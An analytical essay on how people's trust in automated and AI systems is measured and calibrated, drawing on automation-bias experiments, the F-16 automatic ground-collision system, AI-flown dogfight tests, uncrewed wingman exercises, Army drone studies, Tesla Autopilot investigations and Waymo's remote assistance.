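If people misjudge AI because they don't understand it, education might improve their trust without any change to the machine. Horowitz and Kahn examined this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants did the aircraft-identification task that Kahn and colleagues later gave to West Point cadets.

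Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to avoid its advice, people who knew a little to follow it too readily, and experts to fall somewhere in between. The results roughly fit this pattern. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 19% among people least familiar with AI, 29% among those with moderate familiarity, and 22% among the most familiar. On an index that combined familiarity, experience and a short quiz, the corresponding estimates were 20%, 25% and 16%.

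These percentages combine right and wrong advice, which the researchers assigned at random. Someone who switches to the right answer has used the AI well, so a lower rate of switching doesn't necessarily mean better calibration. Experts might have rejected more of the wrong advice, or more advice of both kinds.

The results for experts are also based on few people. The average score on the index was 0.23 out of 1, three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, and only 25 people got both quiz questions completely right. Knowledge of AI was not randomly assigned, so participants who knew more may have differed in other ways.

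The later experiment with cadets filled one of these gaps by examining wrong advice separately. It also weakened Horowitz and Kahn's assumption that the public could stand in for military personnel, because the cadets were much better at identifying aircraft.

Other factors had modest effects. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the switching rate by about 2 percentage points, and harder images raised it by 3 or 4.

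### The missing commanders

The instructor pilots in the icing experiment were professionals doing something close to their normal work, but most of the other participants were students or members of the public. The pilots and nearly all the others dealt with one output or one machine at a time. No participant had to decide whether to send a system on a mission, or had to fly past a weapon that someone else controlled.

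Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that some failures come from decisions high in a military organization rather than from one operator's bias, and suggest studying these failures with teams in a laboratory. One person could choose the battery's mode and limits, a second could handle its labels and a third could choose an aircraft's route. Researchers could then show a confidence display to the operator alone or to all three. A display that helped the operator reject bad labels might also lead the commander to use the battery in more dangerous places, which could cancel out some of the benefit.

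### Can calibration get in the way?

Benk and Sokol argue that trust calibration can make it harder for people and AI to adjust to each other. In most experiments, the AI gives an answer and the person accepts or rejects it. This gives the person no chance to correct the AI's interpretation of the problem, or to rethink what they want with the AI's help.

One framework describes three levels of decision. The lowest is which option to choose. The next is how to choose, for instance by following a rule set in advance, taking small steps or delegating the choice to an AI. The highest is what the goals and options are. Calibrating trust helps someone judge whether delegating to the AI is wise, but it takes the goals and options as given. It also needs a fixed standard of success, which may not exist if talking to the AI changes the person's goals.

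This is a fair criticism of much of the research. The base-defense experiment measured how well people chose between two plans, so participants could not have received credit for thinking of a better third plan.

The argument is weaker as a reason to give up on calibration, and Benk and Sokol don't apply it to well-defined problems such as deciding whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile.

A person who works out a plan with an AI still has to decide how seriously to take its suggestions. Overtrust could be more harmful in planning, because a commander who adopts a bad goal may then pursue it through many individually sensible decisions. De Visser and colleagues include trust calibration in their account of mutual adjustment, in which people and machines keep updating their expectations of each other.

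Benk and Sokol admit that it is hard to judge a decision by its process, since few people would call the hiker's choice a success after a head injury. An experiment could reduce that difficulty. One group of officers could receive an AI's recommended plan, while another could use the AI to question their own goals and list options before choosing a plan. Experienced commanders could then grade the plans without knowing which group wrote each one or how it turned out.

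## Trust in exercises and everyday service: pilots, soldiers and drivers

Since 2014, F-16 pilots have had to decide whether to leave on a system that can take the controls from them close to the ground. Unlike most participants in laboratory experiments, they risk being hurt by the system they are judging.

### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) is meant for a pilot who is about to fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. The pilot may have passed out in a hard turn or lost track of which way is up. *Auto GCAS*, a page from F-16 manufacturer Lockheed Martin, calls such crashes the leading cause of death among F-16 pilots. According to the U.S. Air Force's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*, the system entered the fleet in September 2014.

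*Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) describes how the system works. The computer locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain, projects its path, and compares that path with the height of the ground nearby. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

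The designers' first priority was that the system do no harm, their second was that it not interfere with the pilot, and their third was that it prevent collisions. This order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and they had switched off earlier warning systems that gave too many false alarms. Suppose one version would prevent 98% of crashes when switched on but annoyed half the pilots into turning it off, while another would prevent 80% and 95% of pilots left it on. If the pilots who turned the system off faced the same risks as those who left it on, the first version would prevent 49% of all crashes and the second 76%.

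To find out what pilots would tolerate, the developers asked them to fly toward terrain and pull up at the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The tests indicated that pilots would find an automatic pull-up a nuisance if it began more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

That result ruled out a warning, because even an alert pilot needs at least two seconds to react. Any warning early enough to help would come at least half a second before pilots would welcome it. An automatic pull-up needs no reaction time, but the errors in the map, the sensors and the predicted maneuver must together fit within the same 1.5 seconds. An aircraft descending at 600 feet per second covers 900 feet in that time.

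Development had begun in 1984 and continued for 30 years, with little money for much of that time. In 1996 the team had to look abroad for support, and Sweden joined. *Distrust of Automation* (2021) reports "fierce resistance" from pilots. The case for the system became stronger in 2005–06, when a Pentagon study found that ground-warning systems had not changed the rate of these crashes in fighters.

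### From test pilots to squadrons

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 test pilots for *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*. The pilots cared most that the system did not intervene needlessly. They also valued that it was reliable in tests and pulled up the way they had learned to. They said that two arrows on the display in front of them, which move toward each other as a pull-up approaches, helped them anticipate it.

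Niedober and colleagues surveyed 15 of the system's engineers and interviewed 12 of them. When asked how much automation they would be comfortable with on a ten-level scale, 80% of the engineers and 65% of the test pilots chose level 7, at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the person what it did.

The engineers also marked their trust on a graph against the system's capability. On average, they ended up trusting it slightly less than they thought it deserved, so developers are not always the most trusting group. But the graph can't show whether they judged the system correctly, because people who overtrust a system don't usually know it. The engineers and test pilots had also worked together closely, so their agreement was weak evidence of what pilots in ordinary squadrons would think.

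Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed pilots who flew with the system during its first years in service. Most trusted it, partly because they had heard about pilots it had saved. Pilots also reported that an activation didn't damage their reputation, which matters because a pilot who expected ridicule might turn the system off.

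The arrows could change how pilots flew. Lyons and colleagues had warned that pilots might use them to judge how low they could fly. The system's designers assumed that pilots would fly as they had before, so a pilot who treats the system as a combat aid is using it outside the conditions they planned for.

#### What a save shows

A trainee from an allied country passed out in an F-16 and survived because of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), according to Thuloweit in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*. The trainee met the test squadron at Edwards Air Force Base in California in August 2016. *Distrust of Automation*, a set of slides cleared for release in 2017, reported four confirmed saves. A later, undated count by Lockheed Martin lists 12 saves involving 13 pilots.

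These are unusually clear successes, because an unconscious pilot can't pull up and would almost certainly have crashed without the system. But the count doesn't give a success rate, which would require knowing how many aircraft crashed with the system on.

Pilots learn about needless interventions much faster than about saves. If a squadron has flown 5,000 times without a needless pull-up, it can be 95% confident that needless pull-ups happen less than about once in 1,700 flights, provided the flights are typical and independent. Its pilots can therefore judge from experience whether the system is a nuisance. But the squadron may never have seen a save, so they depend on test results and other squadrons' stories to judge how well the system prevents crashes.

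### Measuring trust during a dogfight

Auto-GCAS takes control for a few seconds. In Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a program run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI handles the maneuvering in a dogfight so the pilot can focus on the wider battle. Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations* reports that the first phase included flights to measure pilots' physiology and their trust in AI.

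The University of Iowa flew these tests in a two-seat L-29 jet trainer with sensors in the cockpit. According to *Automating Flight Control*, the AI produced control inputs and a safety pilot carried them out. Researchers were interested in where the test pilot's head pointed, and considered adapting "miles per disengagement," a measure from self-driving cars, to measure how often the pilot took over.

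The safety pilot made the tests possible but also made trust in the AI harder to measure. A test pilot who seemed relaxed might have trusted the AI, or might have trusted the safety pilot not to carry out a dangerous command.

Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021) describes a contractor's work in the same program to model pilots' trust. In related live flights funded by the US Air Force Test Pilot School, researchers tracked how often pilots disengaged the autonomy, how much they cross-checked it and how hard they were working mentally. The researchers checked these measures against questionnaires, but had not yet determined whether the trust they measured was appropriate, too high or too low.

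A disengagement rate has the same weakness as an overall acceptance rate. A pilot who takes over in 4 of 10 dogfights may have caught the AI's four serious mistakes or interrupted it four times when it was flying well. To tell these apart, researchers need a separate judgment of how well the AI was flying at each moment.

The program later put AI in direct control of the X-62A, a modified F-16. DARPA announced in April 2024 that the aircraft had flown dogfights against a crewed F-16 the previous September, and that the safety pilots aboard had not needed to take over. DARPA did not say which aircraft won. Engineers had changed more than 100,000 lines of software over 21 flights, so a pilot's experience of one flight was only partial evidence of how the AI would behave on the next.

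Researchers are still studying how much a pilot should watch the AI. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) treats this as a problem of dividing attention, because a pilot who watches the autopilot constantly gains little from having it.

### Uncrewed wingmen in 2026

The US Air Force is buying uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), to fly alongside crewed fighters. By December 2026 it had ordered two designs into production, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44, according to Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*. It wants at least 500 by 2032, with the first entering service around the end of the decade. The evidence so far therefore comes only from tests and exercises, not from combat or routine service.

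The Air Force has moved in stages. In an April exercise at Edwards, an experimental unit flew the YFQ-44A, the test version of Anduril's aircraft. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Completes First Experimental Testing with Air Force Operators* reports that the Air Force crew did all the work that Anduril's staff had previously led, from loading weapons to giving the aircraft tasks in flight. The unit later took part in an exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, which the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft at Creech* describes as a realistic operational environment.

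In September the Air Force announced the drones' first large exercise with crewed aircraft (Trevithick (2026), in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*). In October an F-22 pilot controlled an FQ-44 from the cockpit for the first time (Trevithick (2026), in *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*). In November, software from Shield AI flew several of the drones in formation and carried out tactics against aircraft beyond visual range (Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*).

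Having the crews take over the work from Anduril's staff was a useful test of trust because it removed the people who knew the aircraft best. An operator who can manage only with an engineer nearby isn't ready to use the system in war. The accounts describe what the crews did, but not how well they could predict the aircraft's mistakes.

#### What the pilots would need

A Navy tactics instructor said in TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen* that aviators must be able to trust drone wingmen as much as human ones, and would need to fly with them to build that trust. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, similarly said in July that "you have to accumulate a basis for trust over time," and recommended simulations and exercises (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*).

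Trusting a drone as much as a human wingman is a questionable goal. A drone might hold formation better than a person but be much worse at recognizing an unusual situation. The pilot would then do better to trust it more than a human wingman with formation flying, but less with spotting anything unusual.

In *AI Autonomy in the Fight* (2026), a transcript of an Air & Space Forces Association panel, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter programs, said the team currently takes small steps, runs each one thousands of times in simulation, and then flies it. He said that in a recent flight the software did what the team expected. This result supports trust in the behavior the team planned to test, but it doesn't establish how the software would behave against an enemy trying to surprise it.

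Helfrich also said that a human will make any decision to use lethal force. The pilot controlling the drones may therefore be both commander and operator while flying a fighter. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, warned on December 1 that pilots could be overwhelmed by data from all the connected aircraft. Past proposals range from three to eight drones per crewed fighter. If each drone needed two decisions a minute, at five seconds each, three drones would take half the pilot's time. Eight would require 80 seconds of decisions every minute, so the pilot would have to approve some recommendations without considering them, even if they had little trust in the software.

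Helfrich argued in the U.S. Air Force's *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise* (2026) that giving troops an "85% solution" now is far better than making them wait for a perfect one that never comes. Whether that is true depends on how easily pilots can plan around the missing 15%. They can allow for a drone's shorter range more easily than for the risk that it will mistake them for the enemy.

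#### AI agents on the staff

The Air Force also wants staff to have help with planning from AI agents, which are programs that can interpret a goal and coordinate several steps toward it. On the AFA panel, a Google representative suggested using AI tools in the 72-hour cycle in which air operations centers prepare their daily orders. Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI?* that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions before they are comfortable with agents.

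Cropsey wants to introduce such tools in "thin" slices, each narrow enough for people to judge whether the output makes sense. He compared this to the way drivers learn to trust a phone's navigation app, which they start to follow after ignoring its advice and getting stuck in traffic 10 or 15 times.

The comparison shows why slices need to be small. But a driver finds out within the hour whether the app was right, whereas a planner on an air staff may never learn whether a rejected plan would have worked. Tasks with quick, clear feedback, such as checking whether two flights need the same tanker aircraft, would therefore be a better place to build trust than choosing what to attack.

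### Soldiers with armed drones and robots

The US Army project that produced a new trust survey for AI weapons also watched soldiers use the weapons. Mezzacappa and colleagues collected data from 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at six events:

| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | 13 | Planned attacks with imagined robots of 2030 and 2040 |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Assembled four drones, watched them drop munitions and heard explanations of failures |
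| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and a four-legged robot |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Trained and fought mock battles over three weeks |
| Engineering event | 23 | Used a robot and AI planning software on a shared network |
| Live fire | 24 | Used a drone (18 soldiers) or an armed robot (6) against targets |

The survey asked about situations that general questionnaires leave out. Soldiers compared the weapon with a "battle buddy" on tasks such as staying hidden, providing covering fire and avoiding attacks on their own side, and they could explain their answers. These questions are more relevant to combat, but the answers may not measure trust.

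Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded from an early analysis that this version of the questionnaire might not be a clear measure of trust. They used factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people answer in similar ways, on responses from 67 soldiers at three events. One group concerned following the mission plan, another the danger of the device, and a third how the device compared with a soldier. The fourth made little sense, because positive statements about trust counted in the wrong direction. The researchers blamed some confusing questions that asked about two things at once. The sample was also small for this kind of analysis.

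The observation may prove more valuable than the survey. Researchers spent a month with soldiers, from before their training until after the mock battles. Commanders and operators wore audio recorders, and operators also wore body cameras. The recordings could show a commander deciding whether to send a drone and then the operator deciding whether to trust it, which almost no laboratory experiment has captured.

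The team also built a virtual version of the exercises, with the same terrain and controllers, and included mistakes that operators and machines had actually made. Researchers can use it to present many soldiers with the same fault at the same moment and compare their responses, which they cannot do in a live battle because it happens only once. The live exercises are still necessary as a check because soldiers in the virtual version know that nobody can be hurt.

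In the live-fire event, researchers assigned soldiers to groups whose drones succeeded at different rates. This would have been a rare chance to test whether trust in a real weapon depended on its performance, but the event ended when all three drones broke. The armed robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six soldiers could aim it properly and complete a round of practice.

Mezzacappa and colleagues were still processing the recordings when they published in 2025. They haven't reported how much the soldiers trusted the weapons, or whether that trust changed after these failures. So far the project has shown that the Army can collect this evidence from soldiers in the field, but not whether the soldiers' trust was well calibrated.

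### Drivers and the limits of reminders

Cars provide far more data because millions of people use partial automation. These drivers do not receive the training that pilots and soldiers do. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021 after cars using it hit parked emergency vehicles.

The agency reviewed 956 crashes and concluded in April 2024 that Tesla's checks on driver attention were too weak for a system that let drivers do so much. Foreseeable misuse appeared to play a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. In 59 of the 109 crashes with enough data to tell, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact, which is plenty of time for an attentive driver to react.

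Tesla had already recalled more than two million cars in December 2023. A software update made the reminders to pay attention more prominent, and drivers who repeatedly ignored them could temporarily lose access to automatic steering. When NHTSA closed its investigation, it opened another into whether the update was adequate, partly because of 20 crashes in cars that had received it. Those crashes are a reason to investigate, but showing that the update failed would require comparing crashes per mile before and after it, on similar roads.

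The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which had surveyed drivers' confidence in these systems, rated the safeguards on 14 of them in March 2024, finding 11 poor and only one acceptable. Later that year it published a study of 14 people who each drove a Tesla for a month. They covered about 12,000 miles on Autopilot and received 3,858 reminders, or roughly one every three miles.

Drivers usually responded to reminders within seconds, and over the month they let fewer of them escalate to stronger warnings. They may have been paying more attention, or they may have learned when to touch the wheel so they could go back to what they were doing. The car's log would look much the same in either case. Tracking a driver's eyes with a camera gives better evidence of attention than detecting a hand on the wheel, although a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else.

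### The people behind driverless taxis

A passenger in a driverless taxi is only a user and cannot take the wheel. The passenger's trust depends partly on workers they never see. In a confusing situation, such as a blocked lane, a Waymo taxi can request advice from a remote worker, who answers questions or suggests a path while the car's software continues to drive.

Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that it had about 70 of these workers on duty at a time for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That is enough only if few cars need help at once. If each car needed one minute of help an hour, 50 workers would be busy on average, and a storm that tripled the need would raise that to 150.

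Something similar happened in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person. Each request was a precaution by a single car, but so many requests arrived at once that answers came slowly, and cars stopped in the street and blocked traffic.

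No remote worker could have foreseen this from one car's requests. The person who decides how many taxis to run and how many workers to hire, like a commander, has to consider failures that affect the whole fleet. An air force that planned for a few specialists to advise hundreds of drones would face the same problem, and its enemy would be trying to cause such a power cut.

### Routines for adjusting trust

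Organizations use several routines to keep people's trust in line with a system as both of them change:

| Routine | Example | Mainly helps | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged authority | Simulated wingman flights, then real ones | Commander | Finds faults early; no comparison with a faster approach |
| Shared training | Air Force crews take over from Anduril's staff | Operator | Crews ran the aircraft; no published results on calibration |
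| Logs and debriefs | Army recordings of soldiers and commanders | Commander, developer | Can reveal errors; effect on later trust unmeasured |
| Retraining after updates | Briefing crews on changed behavior | Operator | No results from these programs |
| Withdrawal | Suspending Autopilot's steering | Operator, people nearby | Stops misuse for a time; lasting effect unclear |

The F-16 system has better evidence than any of these, combining interviews, years of use and confirmed saves. It succeeded mostly because its design rarely gave pilots a reason to distrust it. A routine that corrects trust afterward is a weaker substitute, but most systems will need one because their developers can't make them as predictable.

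Giving an autonomous system more authority in stages works best when the system can fail each stage. A drone that advances after 20 good flights might have had only easy ones. The commander would learn more if the team decided beforehand which errors would hold the drone back, and included situations likely to cause them.

Logs are most useful when someone reviews ordinary cases as well as accidents. A crew may become too wary if it reads only about failures, or too confident if it reads only about saves. In an air-defense battery, the person running a debrief could pick ten labels at random from the last shift, ask the operators which ones they had believed, and then tell them which were correct. This would measure the resolution of the operators' trust and give them feedback they usually don't get in war.

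Updates will put the most pressure on these routines. Helfrich wants to change the wingmen's software overnight or even between flights, using data from the last mission. That could fix a dangerous fault within hours, but pilots might take off with trust based on the old version. A full course for every update is impractical, so the developer could give pilots a short list of situations in which the new version acts differently. Commanders could keep the aircraft out of those situations until the pilots had practiced them in a simulator.

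People need to set the threshold for withdrawing a system before they are under pressure. If the threshold is low, they will sometimes withdraw a system that is working properly. For example, if a working battery produces one false label per shift on average, and the errors are independent, it will produce three or more by chance in about 8% of shifts. A rule to withdraw it after three in one shift would therefore take it out of service about once every 12 shifts. The commander might accept that in a quiet area, but during an attack it might be better to switch the battery to semi-automatic mode than to turn it off.

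Users get the least from both these routines and the official rules. Neither a pilot who flies over the battery nor a cyclist beside a car on Autopilot attends debriefs or hears about updates. They would probably benefit most from a way to report near misses and hear what happened as a result.

### Why these results are hard to generalize

The people in these studies were not typical. The Auto-GCAS engineers had worked on the system, and Air Force experimental units are likely to attract people who like new technology. Drivers who buy a car with Autopilot may be more trusting than those who don't. Pilots who distrusted a system might also have been reluctant to admit it to researchers working for the Air Force, which had bought the system.

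Much of the remaining evidence is secret. The public doesn't know how often the wingmen did something unexpected in 2026, and companies often keep their crash and intervention data confidential. The published successes therefore come from organizations that choose what to release and have a reason to look good. Leaked failures are also selective, because people rarely leak accounts of uneventful flights.

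None of these field programs has published a comparison with a control group. F-16 pilots' trust rose as they gained experience, but over the same years they also heard about saves, and the system may have improved. Researchers cannot separate the effects of these possible causes by studying only pilots who were exposed to all of them.

An armed force could run a better test of a new debriefing method or confidence display without denying it to any squadron. Since these usually can't reach every squadron at once, commanders could choose by lottery which squadrons get them first, then compare how well pilots in the early and late groups tell the autonomous system's good advice from its bad. The Air Force would then know whether the new method or display had been worth introducing.
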